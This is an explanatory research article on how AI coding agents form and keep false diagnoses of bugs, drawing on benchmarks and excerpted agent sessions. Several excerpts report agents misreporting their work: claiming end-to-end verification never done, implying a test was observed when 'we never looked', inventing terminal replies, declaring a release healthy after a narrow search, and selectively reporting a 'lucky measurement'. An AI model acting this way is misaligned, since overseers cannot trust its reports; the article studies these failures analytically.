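# Self-reinforcing false diagnoses in agentic debugging sessions

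## How an agent debugs, and what makes a false diagnosis self-reinforcing

A self-reinforcing false diagnosis is a wrong explanation of a software bug that an AI agent states while debugging and that then changes how the agent interprets later evidence. The agent starts to see test results and log lines that have little bearing on the cause as confirmation. It adds further claims to make everything fit, and can end the session with a consistent but false account of the bug. "Diagnosis" here means only the agent's stated account of the bug's cause, which can be as short as half a sentence.

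### The loop of command and result

A language model can only take in and produce text, so it relies on an ordinary program, called the harness, to open files and run programs. The harness runs the model's commands, manages the text the model receives and decides when the session stops. An agent is a language model that works with a harness in a loop, issuing commands and reading their results until the session stops. UT Austin lecture slides on coding agents describe one pass through the loop. The model chooses to run a project's tests, the harness checks whether its rules allow that, and the operating system runs them. The result (two tests failed, fourteen passed) becomes part of the model's next input.

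Each pass is a turn, in which the model writes something and receives a reply from the environment or the user. OpenAI uses the word more broadly. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which describes the company's coding agent Codex, a turn covers everything between a user's request and the agent's final answer, possibly hundreds of commands. An observation is text that comes from outside the model, such as a test result, a log or a file listing. The trajectory is the full record of statements, commands and results in order. Anthropic also calls it a transcript, and distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the environment's actual final state. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

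The context is all the text the model reads before it writes its next step, including its own earlier statements. According to Bolin, Codex resends the conversation with every query, and the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. A sentence the agent wrote at turn 3 is therefore still there word for word at turn 40, among the test results. Codex also resends the model's reasoning in encrypted form. Each message has a label for its source, but no label shows which of the agent's statements it checked and which it guessed. The harness replaces the text with a shorter version only when it grows too long, which is called compaction. An early guess may or may not survive this step.

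### A small invented bug

Suppose an online shop has a function that counts a month's orders but wrongly stops at the start of the month's last day. The March total then leaves out every order from 31 March. In a test with three March orders, the function returns two instead of three. The missing order is timestamped 23:30 on 31 March.

At turn 1 the agent runs the test and sees it fail. At turn 2 it opens the test file, notices the order's late hour, and writes that a time-zone conversion is pushing the order into April. This guess is reasonable and easy to check, because an order from noon on the 31st would go missing under the real bug but not under a time-zone shift of an hour or two. The agent does not check. At turn 3 it opens the log and finds a startup warning that no time zone is configured and the program will use UTC. The warning appears in every run, including runs where all tests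 pass, but the agent writes that the log confirms the time-zone problem. At turn 4 it sets the time zone, reruns the test, and still gets two. The failed fix is evidence against the diagnosis, but the agent writes that a cache must be holding the old timestamps, and at turn 5 it looks for the cache.

The session has the four parts that make up a self-reinforcing false diagnosis:

1. The agent makes a claim about the cause without enough support. It had one late timestamp to go on.
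2. The claim stays in the context, so the model reads it again before every later step.
3. The agent reads later observations in the light of the claim. A routine warning counts in its favour, and a failed fix does not count against it.
4. The agent builds new claims on the old one. The stale cache has no evidence behind it and is there to save the time-zone story, a move that researchers call hallucination snowballing when the added claims are false.

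Unsupported claims often stay in an agent's context, usually without serious harm. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, checked the written reasoning of four models in 400 runs on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software tasks. A run contained 191 checkable claims on average, and at least 9.6% of all claims were false. Of the runs that solved their task, 96.7% contained at least one false claim. Sometimes the final code did not rely on the false claim, and sometimes the agent discovered the error. One model, for example, assumed that a library treats version 5.4 as equal to 5.4.0, then dropped the assumption when its own check failed. Because false claims are nearly universal, a self-reinforcing false diagnosis has to be defined by how the claim affects the agent's interpretation of what it reads later.

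*DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, describes something close to the full pattern in real code. Agents often narrowed their search early to one subdirectory, after which keyword searches no longer found the right class and the run drifted towards a "wrong but coherent diagnosis". The early commitment affected both which observations the agent received and how it interpreted them. These effects are hard to separate in a real session because the diagnosis guides the next command.

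### Failures that look similar

An agent can get stuck without holding any false theory. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026) shows one that kept running the same test script on a bug in the astronomy library astropy and getting the same output. Existing labels do not always distinguish this from compounding error. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures from more than 3,100 runs, and its category "history error accumulation" includes both a web agent that repeats a click that does not work and a database agent whose early table leaves out a filter, making every later figure too high. The faulty table is closer to a self-reinforcing diagnosis, but the error is in the data and would still make later figures too high if the agent's own words were removed from the context.

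A self-reinforcing false diagnosis distorts how an agent interprets later observations, whereas a single wrong answer has no later observations to distort. It also differs from deliberate deception because the agent spends its own turns acting on the claim, while a deceiving agent tries to make someone else accept a claim it does not act on itself.

Agreement with a user's mistake is the related effect that most complicates experiments on self-reinforcing diagnoses. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave agents a question, a small collection of invented documents to search and, in some runs, a remark from a user who believed a particular wrong answer but asked the agent to check. The remark cut accuracy by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and had no detectable effect on three of the Claude models. Xiao and Yu point out that biased reading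 could explain the losses, but so could trust in the user or a tendency to please. An experiment on self-reinforcement therefore has to put the false claim into the agent's own earlier output, where the agent may be less likely to challenge it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models openly rejected a wrong claim far less often when it was labelled as their own thought than when the same words came from a user or a tool.

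### The test: take the claim away

A false diagnosis is self-reinforcing if the agent would have read later observations differently had it not made the early claim. An agent that is wrong at turn 2 and still wrong at turn 30 does not necessarily meet this condition. For example, the model may misunderstand how a library handles dates, and would have misread the log whatever it had written before.

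This can be made exact. Let *h* be the history with the claim in it, *h′* the same history without the claim, and *o* a later observation. Let *S* be the event that the agent treats *o* as support for the diagnosis. With the code and files in the same state on both sides, the effect of the claim at that observation is

Pr(*S* | *h*, *o*) − Pr(*S* | *h′*, *o*).

A difference above zero means the claim is gaining support from its own presence, while a difference of zero means the agent is merely persisting. The terms are probabilities because a model picks its words partly at random. The same context can therefore produce different readings, so a fair comparison takes many runs on each side.

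In the shop example, the experimenter would make many copies of the session at turn 3, delete the time-zone sentence from each, and have the agent read the log again. If the agent ignores the startup warning in most copies, the sentence caused it to focus on the warning in the original session. If it still focuses on the warning in most copies, the model would have blamed time zones even without the sentence.

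Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that blaming a failure on an agent's history requires evidence from an experiment that freezes the session midway, changes only the history the agent sees, and lets the session continue. They list four ways to change the history: repair the error, attribute the same words to another source, replace the error with inert text of the same length, or insert an error where there was none. The inert text keeps the length constant because a shorter context might itself change the agent's behaviour.

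If the agent has already acted on its claim by changing the time-zone setting, deleting the sentence that states the claim leaves an altered file that nothing in the history explains. To measure the claim's whole effect, the comparison has to begin before the edit or change the file and the history together. Saving a session's full state is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored byte-identical snapshots of an environment whose tools failed at random, and the restored copies diverged from the original run in 9 of 24 cases at a low failure rate and 20 of 24 at a higher one. The snapshots had left out the position of the random-number generator, and restoring that as well removed every divergence.

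The comparison also needs an unaltered control run, because a second attempt can succeed by chance. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a benchmark in which a model tries to rescue a failed run of an office-work agent by replacing a single action. They let the agent continue five times from the replacement and five times from the original action, and score only the difference in success.

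### Why a trajectory seldom settles the question

The false claim at turn 2 of the shop session may not have caused the two mistakes that followed, because a hard bug can cause all three. The missing order was placed at 23:30, which suggests a time zone problem to anyone who looks at it, whether at turn 2 or turn 3. If the first mention of time zones were removed, the agent might well come up with the idea again, so the trajectory alone doesn't show whether the claim caused the later mistakes.

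The common-cause explanation has some support. Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, looked for bad habits such as search loops in 2,500 coding-agent trajectories and found that the habits mainly indicated how difficult the tasks were. The counts from Wang, Huang and colleagues also support this explanation. Failed runs contained more false claims than successful ones (25.2 against 17.9 on average), mostly because they contained more claims of every kind. The share of claims that were false was only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points higher in failed runs. If false claims regularly led to more false claims and caused runs to fail, one might expect a larger gap, although an average over whole runs could hide a few where this happened.

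The delay between an error and its visible signs makes trajectories even harder to interpret. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, note that a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50. In the 1,184 failed runs that *Failure as a Process* (2026) examines, the failure became locked in a median of one step after the decisive error, but visible signs often appeared much later. Automated tools tend to pick out the visible sign instead of the original error. *TrajAudit* (2026), a tool that searches coding trajectories for the earliest decisive error, found it only 19% to 26% of the time when it was in the first fifth of the run. When the tool missed, it picked a step that was too late in 81% of cases, by 14.5 steps on average.

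In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) took failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software issues. They restarted the agent many times from successive points in each run and recorded how often it still succeeded. Four strong models had marked the "first mistake" in 47 of these runs. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success did not fall. In the four runs they examined closely, the step that caused the failure was usually the one where the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis, and it often looked harmless. In a bug from the plotting library matplotlib, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong class, and its success rate fell from 9 in 32 restarts to 0 in 32.

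The restarts are good evidence that early diagnoses matter, and they show where the loss occurs. But each restart keeps everything up to the chosen step, including the search, its output and whatever the agent concluded from it. Unlike the removal test, the restarts therefore can't separate the effect of the agent's claim from the effect of the search and its output.

To isolate a false claim's effect on how an agent interprets evidence, someone has to plant the claim or remove it. Wang, Huang and colleagues did part of this. In failed runs, they identified 182 false claims behind specific defects and sent the agent a correction just before it submitted its work. The agent then fixed the linked defect in 89.0% of cases, so the defects evidently depended on the false claims. But the correction supplied the right answer at the end of the run, so the result cannot show whether the claim had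 distorted how the agent interpreted evidence earlier. They also did not examine how false claims depend on one another.

*Ask WhAI* (2025) tested the effect of hiding earlier notes from agents, though in a simulated medical case rather than in debugging. Early notes in the patient's record strongly shaped how agents reasoned about later evidence, even when that evidence contradicted the notes. Hiding the notes weakened this effect.

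Xiao and Yu gave search agents a fabricated history of ten steps down a dead end and compared it with ten equally long steps of neutral searching, which is the length control that Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask for. Without any history, Qwen3-Next always moved to a productive line of search. It did so in 87% of runs with the neutral history and 23.5% with the dead end. Length therefore accounts for 13 percentage points of the fall, and the content of the history for the other 63.5. These histories contained searches and results rather than a stated diagnosis, so they bear on the third part of the definition only indirectly. Seven other models showed the same effect at 3.6 to 17.4 points and one, MiniMax M2.5, showed none, so any single model is a poor guide to the rest.

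## Three recorded sessions, turn by turn

Three published sessions let a reader follow an agent's unsupported claim from the turn where it appears to the turn where it ends. One is a failed debugging run, and the other two come from engineering work inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Nobody reran these sessions without the claim, so none can pass the removal test. But the excerpts preserve the order of events: the first unsupported claim, what the agent built on it, the contrary evidence, and what ended the claim. That order often helps distinguish a claim that changed how the agent read later evidence from a guess the agent never checked.

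### A two-line fix in astropy

In 2025 Surge AI ran three models on a version of SWE-bench in which an agent must fix real bugs using only shell commands, and had professional programmers read every failed trajectory. The company sells training data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in failures that better training might prevent. One task was to fix a bug in astropy. When a user saved a table as a web page, astropy ignored the number formats the user had chosen, such as scientific notation, and wrote the numbers at full precision. The correct fix adds two lines. One gives the table's columns to the object that handles the data, and the other calls an existing function that sets the formats.

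Gemini 2.5 Pro began by finding the right file, html.py, and printing it. The file was too long for the terminal, which showed only the beginning and end, with a warning that a large part of the middle was missing. Two lines that mattered for the bug were visible, but the class they belonged to (a template that groups related functions) was in the missing part. Gemini wrote that it had "reviewed the code" and that the class inherits from (takes over the functions of) another class called BaseWriter. This was the first unsupported claim, and it was false because BaseWriter does not exist, as a search for the name would have shown.

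Over the next few turns Gemini built a diagnosis around the invented class. Surge AI distinguishes between what an agent has seen, what it remembers from training and what it has guessed. Gemini's diagnosis mixed all three:

| Gemini's statement | Likely origin | The actual code |
|---|---|---|
| The class has a `write` function that produces the page | Remembered | Correct |
| The class inherits from `BaseWriter` | Guessed | No such class |
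| `BaseWriter` has a function `_get_col_str_iters` that applies the formats | Guessed | No such function |
| That function calls `get_str_vals`, which handles the formats | Half remembered | `get_str_vals` exists, but takes different arguments and does something else |
| `write` uses `col.info.iter_str_vals()` instead | Seen | Correct |

Gemini wrote out the code of the nonexistent function, including a comment explaining its purpose. It also printed core.py, the file where it had placed BaseWriter. The terminal truncated this output too, leaving out all the relevant code, and Gemini again did not notice. It concluded that `write` bypasses the function that applies the formats, and that replacing `iter_str_vals` with `get_str_vals` would fix the bug.

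The change affected a single line, but Gemini could not find it. Within one block of reasoning, it wrote search commands and, without running them, made up the terminal's replies. These replies put the line at 365, then 364, then 362, but it was at 440. After an error, Gemini ran a real search and got the right position. It wrote that its earlier command rested on "a misunderstanding of the file's contents", then went ahead with the same fix at the correct line.

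The strongest contrary evidence came when the fix ran. Python stopped with a TypeError because Gemini's code had passed `get_str_vals` an argument that it does not accept. The function therefore could not work as Gemini had described, and the whole diagnosis depended on that description. Gemini called the error "unexpected" and suggested that other code might have replaced the function while the program was running. It also raised the possibility that the data object "is not what I think it is". That was the right possibility to investigate, but Gemini never went back to study the code properly.

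Gemini treated a later error, a NameError, as evidence for its diagnosis. Python raises a NameError when code uses an undefined name. Gemini wrote that this error and other clues suggested that the writer should have a data attribute holding the formatting information. One of those other clues was the line `self.data.header.cols = cols`. The first of the two missing lines belongs directly below it.

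After that, Gemini struggled with IndentationErrors, which Python raises when a line begins with the wrong number of spaces. It attributed them to sed, its text-editing command, and repeatedly wrote that the logic of the fix was sound. Gemini was probably right about sed. But Python does not run a file with broken indentation, so these errors had no bearing on whether the logic was sound, and the earlier TypeError was already evidence against it. After 39 turns and 693 changed lines, Gemini gave up and left the code broken. Its last message still described the core logic of the fix as "clear".

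This session has all four parts of a self-reinforcing false diagnosis, and the readings of the TypeError and the NameError are good evidence for the third. It is less certain how much of this depended on the BaseWriter sentence. If an experimenter deleted that sentence, the cut-off file would still be in the context and Gemini's memory of the library would still be patchy, so Gemini might well invent a similar class again.

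The other two models saw the same cut-off file, and both fixed the bug. Claude Sonnet 4 also imagined inheritance relationships that did not exist, so the task seems to invite this kind of guess. When its code failed, it investigated again and eventually found the correct fix, so a false guess about the class structure did not always lead to failure. GPT-5 noticed that text was missing, re-read the file and solved the bug at the first attempt.

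Surge AI describes only one run of each model on this task, which is too few to separate differences between the models from luck, and it calls Gemini's run extreme. The models also date from 2025, and Anthropic alone has since released several newer ones, most recently the two in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Gemini's run shows how a false diagnosis can grow, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens with current agents.

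### A release that the agent called healthy

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks published in June, includes excerpts from employees' sessions with a nearly finished version. In one of them, a user had just switched on a change to a live service and asked the agent to watch for trouble. At turn 146 the agent reported that the first six minutes or so looked healthy, with "No error movement at all so far". It had searched for only one kind of error and found none, which could not support a claim about errors in general. An hour later, at turn 159, the agent still saw no reason to switch the change off.

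Meanwhile, 77,000 errors had accumulated under other names. At turn 229, once it was clear that the service had a serious problem, the agent acknowledged that it had been searching for the wrong name. It also raised its estimate of affected requests from between 37,000 and 54,000 to about a million. The first estimate had relied on a log entry that requests produce when they finish normally, so it missed the many affected requests that never did.

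In both cases the agent searched too narrowly and treated what it found as complete. Gemini had the contrary evidence about the TypeError in front of it and explained it away, whereas the agent watching the release had not found the 77,000 errors and so could not misread them. The "healthy" report might still have made the agent less inclined to look for other errors, much as early commitment narrows the search in benchmark runs. But an agent that simply repeated its first search would get zero again even if someone had deleted the report. Anthropic did not publish the steps between turns 146 and 159, so the excerpts show only that the agent made a guess without checking it and later repeated it. The guess was about the state of the service, and it became a diagnosis only when the agent tried to explain the incident.

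That explanation contained another mistake. The agent had listed a third type of error as part of the incident, copying it from a subagent, a separate copy of the model that it had sent to do part of the work. At turn 425 the user asked whether this was right, and at turn 426 the agent compared the times. The alert had gone off at 21:34, about three and a half minutes before the change went live, so the change could not have caused it. The subagent had noted that the alert came four minutes before the change went live, so the agent had copied the contrary evidence along with the claim.

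This is closer to the startup warning in the shop example, because the agent fitted an unrelated event into an account it already had, but here the incident was real. An agent can overstate the evidence for a broadly correct account in the same way, and a check of only the final answer would miss the error. At turn 482 the agent wrote that this was the third time in the review that the user's doubts had "caught something real".

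### A credential collision that nobody tested

In another session from the same card, the agent was helping a user look for bugs in a credential vault, which stores the secret tokens that programs use to log in to other services. They were looking at what happens when two vaults attached to the same agent both hold a token with the same name. At turn 139 the agent wrote that the program would receive only one of the tokens, and that which one was "indeterminate". It then reasoned that every customer's vault would contain tokens with the same names, so one customer's requests might use another customer's credentials, which would be a serious security flaw.

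The agent had created a test session to investigate the collision but had done nothing in it. Its first unsupported claim was that the choice of token was indeterminate, and in the same message it inferred a security flaw from that claim. Sixty turns later, at turn 199, the user asked whether there was a real problem or only a generous interpretation "without actual proof". The agent checked and reported at turn 201 that the test session had "zero events". At turn 202 it added that its wording had implied an observation when "we never looked".

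The collision theory could still be true, because an empty test session is not evidence against it. The agent had to withdraw only the impression that it had tested the theory, so this may not have been a false diagnosis. The excerpts show the agent making a claim without enough support and building a further claim on it, but they contain no later test result or log that it misread because of its theory, so they fit only part of the definition.

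Anthropic could easily have missed the mistake, because the finding looked like any other in the test report. A user's question led the agent to check, as one had with the third error type in the release session. Fresh-context review is meant to raise the same kind of doubt without relying on a person.

### Why the counts are not a rate

Anthropic took these excerpts from a sample of 886 day-to-day uses of the model. Claude itself searched the transcripts for problems, using two prompts. One asked for unambiguous problems that seemed fixable, and the other for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. Anthropic then published the size of each group of similar problems:

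| Problem | Uses | Share of the sample | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 of 886 | 4.6% | The release |
| Reported work as done or verified when it was not | 16 of 886 | 1.8% | A revenue report |
| Invented details that it had never observed | 3 of 886 | 0.3% | The credential collision |

None of these figures measures how often self-reinforcing diagnoses occur, because a guess stated as fact meets only the first part of the definition. The guess may be right, it may have nothing to do with a bug, or the agent may drop it as soon as it sees contrary evidence.

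In the revenue report session, the agent made a false claim about its own work but later dropped it. After changing the workflow that produces the report, the agent ran checks that inspect a program without executing it, then wrote at turn 36 that it had verified the work "end-to-end". The user ran the workflow at turn 37 and got an error. By turn 40, the agent had acknowledged that it never ran the workflow itself. It didn't explain the error away or build anything on the false claim.

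The counts could also be too low. In the published examples, something exposed the mistake, usually a failure or a user's objection. A coherent false diagnosis that nobody challenges leaves fewer signs in a transcript. The counts also depend heavily on what is treated as a problem. Wang, Huang and colleagues checked claims one by one and found false ones in nearly every successful run. Anthropic looked for mistakes that would surprise a colleague, in different work and with a different model, and found far fewer.

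The sample also has the wrong denominator, because it covers all kinds of everyday work. Calculating a rate would require the number of debugging sessions and the number of those in which a false claim changed how the agent read later evidence. Anthropic uses one label that comes closer, for cases where the agent repeated a mistake despite having access to a correction, but none of the five examples in the Mythos 5 card has that label. The label would also cover an agent that overlooked a note in its memory files, which need not involve a false theory.

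### Sessions from other system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, includes a session in which the agent abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one, the reverse of what happened in Gemini's session. A user and the agent were simplifying a harness that added a dummy reply, "Acknowledged.", whenever a background result arrived as a user message. The user doubted the need for this reply, which would be necessary only if Anthropic's service rejected two user messages in a row.

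The agent first agreed, correctly, that the dummy reply was unnecessary, and offered an unchecked theory that the reply's real purpose was to help the harness reuse stored computation. In its next answer it dropped this theory and said the reply was necessary after all. It claimed that Anthropic's service requires user and assistant messages to alternate and returns an error otherwise, and supported this with an outdated sentence from the documentation, which it recalled from memory. It then used the supposed rule to explain the harness's design. It reasoned that because the harness works with several companies' models, its programmers must have applied the strictest company's rule to all of them.

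The user asked for a test. The agent sent two consecutive user messages, first through an intermediate library and then directly to the service. Both requests succeeded, which disproved the theory.

Anthropic calls this a "confabulation cascade". Confabulation means inventing plausible details without intending to deceive. The session includes an unsupported claim and another built on it, but the first answer did not become self-reinforcing. It resembles Gemini's session in what the agent accepted as evidence. Gemini treated terminal replies it had invented as real, and Mythos Preview relied on a remembered quotation that it could have checked with a single request.

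An agent can make several errors in one session without one causing another. In another excerpt from the same card, the agent wrote a tutorial on optimising software for a particular kind of chip. Over 38 turns the user caught four factual errors, which Anthropic describes as independent. Near the end, the agent reported that a training run had finished after processing all of its target data. When the user doubted this, the agent looked again and found that it had mistaken the target for the amount processed so far. The model's loss, a measure of its errors in training, was also too high for a finished run. There is no sign that an earlier claim caused the agent's misreading.

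Agents also sometimes favour convenient results without being deceived by them. In a third excerpt, an agent ran about 160 extra experiments at the end of a performance task, mostly rerunning identical code in the hope of a faster time. In its notes, it called one result a "lucky measurement", and it recorded an outlier as a new best while noting that the typical time was slower. This is better described as knowingly selective reporting than as a false diagnosis, because the agent had written down the correct interpretation.

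Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of another of Anthropic's system cards, relays a case in which an agent's earlier diagnosis had too little influence. Mythos Preview investigated why a server was broken or running behind, then used data from that same server to confidently contradict a colleague's analysis. If the agent had applied its own diagnosis, it would have been wary of the data. Evidently, a statement in the context does not always affect how an agent interprets what comes next.

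All of these excerpts come from a biased selection. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic searched internal problem reports for representative cases that were easy to share, so someone had usually noticed the mistake already. For the Mythos 5 card, it chose examples partly because they were severe and easy to understand. A session in which nobody noticed the false diagnosis was unlikely to appear in either card.

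Anthropic's other cards suggest that unsupported claims remained common through 2026, though they say less about reinforcement:

- In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, which came before Mythos 5, Anthropic labels its first example as both a fabrication and an ignored correction. That combination is closer to the pattern than anything in the Mythos 5 excerpts, because it involves a correction that failed to take hold.
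- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer that it was unsure of.
- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, quotes no sessions but reports that the model "often states easy-to-check guesses as facts" and repeatedly tries actions that are not working. Anthropic describes the model's weaknesses as more modest than those of some earlier models.
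- In the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November, Anthropic still finds "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. But that finding comes from a biology exercise, where the model cited papers of only shallow relevance and overrated the novelty of small variations.

The Mythos 5.1 card also includes results from CoBench, an internal test of diagnosis. Anthropic gives a model the code, logs, messages and documents as they stood at some past moment, and asks for the root cause of a problem that its engineers later solved. A model then grades the answer against the cause the engineers identified. Mythos 5.1 scored somewhat higher than Mythos 5 and slightly lower than Opus 5, possibly because it tended to run shorter investigations. CoBench covers real problems and does not depend on a user noticing a mistake, so it is a better way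 to measure wrong diagnoses than a collection of excerpts. But it grades only the final answer, so an agent that makes one bad guess and stops can get the same score as one that spends forty turns explaining away the evidence.

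## Where the first mistaken claim comes from

Gemini's false account of astropy began when it filled a gap in the terminal output from memory. The agent watching the release searched for one kind of error and generalised from the result. Studies of many runs find both habits, as well as agents that follow a bug report to the symptom instead of the cause and agents that answer before they have the facts. Most of these studies record where an agent looked or whether its final answer was right, so they are better evidence about how a false diagnosis starts than about how it grows. Wang, Bai and colleagues separate the start from the growth in their list of failures in long runs, which has one category for false assumptions and another for accumulated history errors.

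### Guessing what a tool would have shown

An agent may guess information that it could easily look up. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, gave six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) the alerts from 300 faults in two cloud applications. For each fault, a model had to list three likely causes in order of probability and, for each cause, trace how the fault had spread from component to component. One version of the task included a full map of the system in the prompt, while another required the model to look up the connections with simple tools.

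Qwen 3 4B, the second smallest of the six models, used the tools to explore the map in only 23.4% of runs, against about 94.5% for the others. On the easier application, it gave at least one real path for 24% of faults when the map was in the prompt, but for only 2% when it had to use the tools. Llama 3.3, a larger model that did explore, improved from 61% with the map in the prompt to 73% with the tools. The tools therefore provided the information a model needed, but Qwen mostly made up the connections instead of looking them up.

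Riddell and colleagues have a separate label for a more blatant version, in which a model writes that it cannot call a tool, assumes what the tool would return, and later cites the assumed result as evidence. Gemini did much the same when it invented terminal replies. Qwen 3 4B is far weaker than the models people now use for debugging, so its rate is little guide to theirs.

### Bug reports that describe the symptom

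People who report a bug have usually seen the failure but not its cause. In a distributed system, which runs on several machines that must stay in step, the two can be far apart in the code. *DistDebug-Bench* tests whether agents can trace one to the other, using 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems, including the database search engine Elasticsearch and the container manager Kubernetes. The agent receives the original bug report, any attached logs, and the code as it stood before the fix. It must identify the lines responsible but not repair them. The instructions discourage long tests, so the agent must reach most of its conclusions by reading.

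For each bug, three people worked backwards from the developers' fix and marked the smallest stretches of old code that contained the cause. They marked 219 blocks, with a median length of four lines, and 55 of the bugs have more than one. The main score, block coverage, is the share of a bug's marked blocks that the agent's answer reaches. The benchmark averages it over three attempts at each bug and then over all the bugs.

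GPT-6 Astra had the best score of 17 combinations of model and harness, at 72.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.8%, well within the margin of about seven points either way. GPT-6 Astra found 86.1% of the right files, so it often opened the right file and then identified the wrong lines. It named 3.3 blocks per answer on average, and fewer than half were right.

The score depends heavily on the wording of the report. Among bugs without a usable stack trace (a list of the functions that were running when the program failed), GPT-6 Astra covered 94.8% of the blocks when the report named a faulty function, and 65.6% when it named no faulty function, class or file. The older GPT-5.2-Codex fell from 82.8% to 44.9%. The two groups contain different bugs, 16 in the first and 42 in the second, and those with vague reports may be harder for other reasons too. A cleaner test would compare results on the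 same bug with and without the function's name in the report.

A stack trace can also point to the wrong component. In seven bugs, the trace began in a different component from the cause, and the report named no faulty code. GPT-5.2-Codex covered 14.3% of the blocks for these bugs, well below its score on vague reports with no trace. Seven bugs are too few to conclude that a misleading trace is worse than none, but 12 of the 17 other combinations also did badly on them, scoring under 40%.

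The cloud experiments provide better evidence that prominent but misleading information causes errors, because Riddell and colleagues withheld one kind of alert at a time while keeping the faults the same. The models became less accurate without logs or performance measurements, but usually improved without alerts about calls between services. The share of valid paths then rose by as much as 28 percentage points, and the share of correct causes by as much as six or seven. When the models had those alerts, they concentrated on which service called which and neglected other connections, such as two services running on the same machine. The models also sometimes blamed the component that reported a problem. For example, when a web service logged an error "in a downstream service", a model might name the web service as the cause.

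### ZooKeeper-2845 and the search that stayed in one directory

ZooKeeper keeps identical copies of a small database on several servers. The servers elect a leader, and a majority of them, called a quorum, must agree on each change. The report for bug ZooKeeper-2845 describes how one server can end up with data that the others lack:

1. Server C, the leader, writes a change called T1 to its log on disk.
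2. Servers A and B restart before they receive T1, and form a new quorum without it.
3. Server C restarts later and replays T1 from its log. It now holds an entry that A and B do not have.

The report is mostly about elections and quorums, and ZooKeeper has a directory called `server/quorum`. But the main cause is one level up, in the function that shuts a server down. To speed up elections, developers had earlier changed ZooKeeper to keep its in-memory database instead of discarding it. The shutdown function therefore left old data in place, which survived into the next quorum.

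*DistDebug-Bench* compares two attempts by GPT-5.3-Codex. Both began by searching for terms related to database retention. One attempt then searched for terms from the code that synchronises servers, read that code, and concluded that synchronisation was at fault. The other also searched for "clear" and "shutdown", opened the shutdown function and found the cause.

The wrong theory was coherent because the synchronisation code is involved in the failure, so an agent that reads only this code keeps finding relevant details. *DistDebug-Bench* calls this early narrowing "tunnel vision". The directory only partly explains the mistake, though. The benchmark's printed answer for this bug lists a second block in a file inside `server/quorum`, so an agent that never left the directory could still have found part of the cause.

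In another bug, ZooKeeper-3769, every run opened the right log, but the outcome depended on how the agent searched it. Successful runs searched for the word "Exception" and found the crucial error. Failed runs searched for messages about elections or read particular line numbers, and found only minor errors unrelated to the cause. Searching for election messages makes sense only if the agent already suspects that elections are involved. An agent can therefore let a theory limit what it sees before it has written the theory down.

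Small early differences of this kind are common. When GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex each tried every bug three times, the first source file they opened differed between attempts on 27 to 32 of the 120 bugs, depending on the model. For 16 bugs, GPT-5.5 found all the marked blocks in at least one attempt but not in all three. Chance in the early steps might explain why the same model solves a bug once and fails the next time, since the bug's difficulty doesn't change between attempts.

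### Do agents recover from a wrong start?

*DistDebug-Bench* concludes that agents "rarely revise initial hypotheses", and supports this with a measure called late recovery. A run counts as a late recovery if none of the files in its final diagnosis was among the first two source files it opened. Of 124 runs with usable records, 26 were late recoveries (21%). Of the 80 successful runs, only 9 were (11%).

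In most of the other 71 successful runs, the agent had probably opened a correct file at the start and had nothing to recover from. A low rate of late recovery among successes therefore does not show that agents fail to revise, since it could mean that they are good at choosing where to begin.

Subtracting the successes shows that the measure also counts 17 of the 44 failed runs, or 39%, as "late recoveries". These agents moved away from the files they opened first but still ended up with a wrong answer, and some may have left the right file for a wrong one. If agents failed mainly because they stuck to their starting point, the failed runs should show less movement than the successful ones, but they show more than three times as much.

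It would be useful to know how often runs that started in the wrong place still reached the right answer, but the published counts allow almost any rate. Suppose the nine successful late recoveries were the only successes with a wrong start. If all 44 failed runs also started wrong, then 9 of 53 wrong starts ended well, or 17%. If only ten of the failed runs started wrong, the rate would be 9 in 19, nearly half. According to the benchmark's appendix, the late-recovery measure does not prove that an agent reasoned its way back. In the matplotlib restarts by Shen, Tang and colleagues, no run succeeded after the wrong search. This is stronger evidence that recovery can be rare, but it covers only one bug.

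A small repair experiment in *DistDebug-Bench* comes closer to testing what a diagnosis does to later work. For six bugs, GPT-5.4 had produced both a diagnosis that reached the marked code and one that missed it. A repair agent then tried each bug three times with the good diagnosis, three times with the bad one and three times with none:

| Diagnosis supplied | Attempts that edited the marked code |
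|---|---|
| Good | 9 of 18 |
| None | 2 of 18 |
| Bad | 0 of 18 |

The good diagnosis clearly helped. The bad one may have done harm, but a difference of two attempts could easily be chance. The repair agent also received the diagnosis in its instructions, which it had reason to trust, rather than stating it itself.

### Answering before the facts are in

An agent's early guess about a bug is often reasonable, but it causes trouble when the agent treats it as settled. When GPT-5.4 had to diagnose 66 of the benchmark's bugs from the reports alone, it named about 43% of the right files, compared with 76% when it could also see the code. None of these reports contained the exact name of a faulty file or function, so the model was relying on other clues and on what it remembered of the systems.

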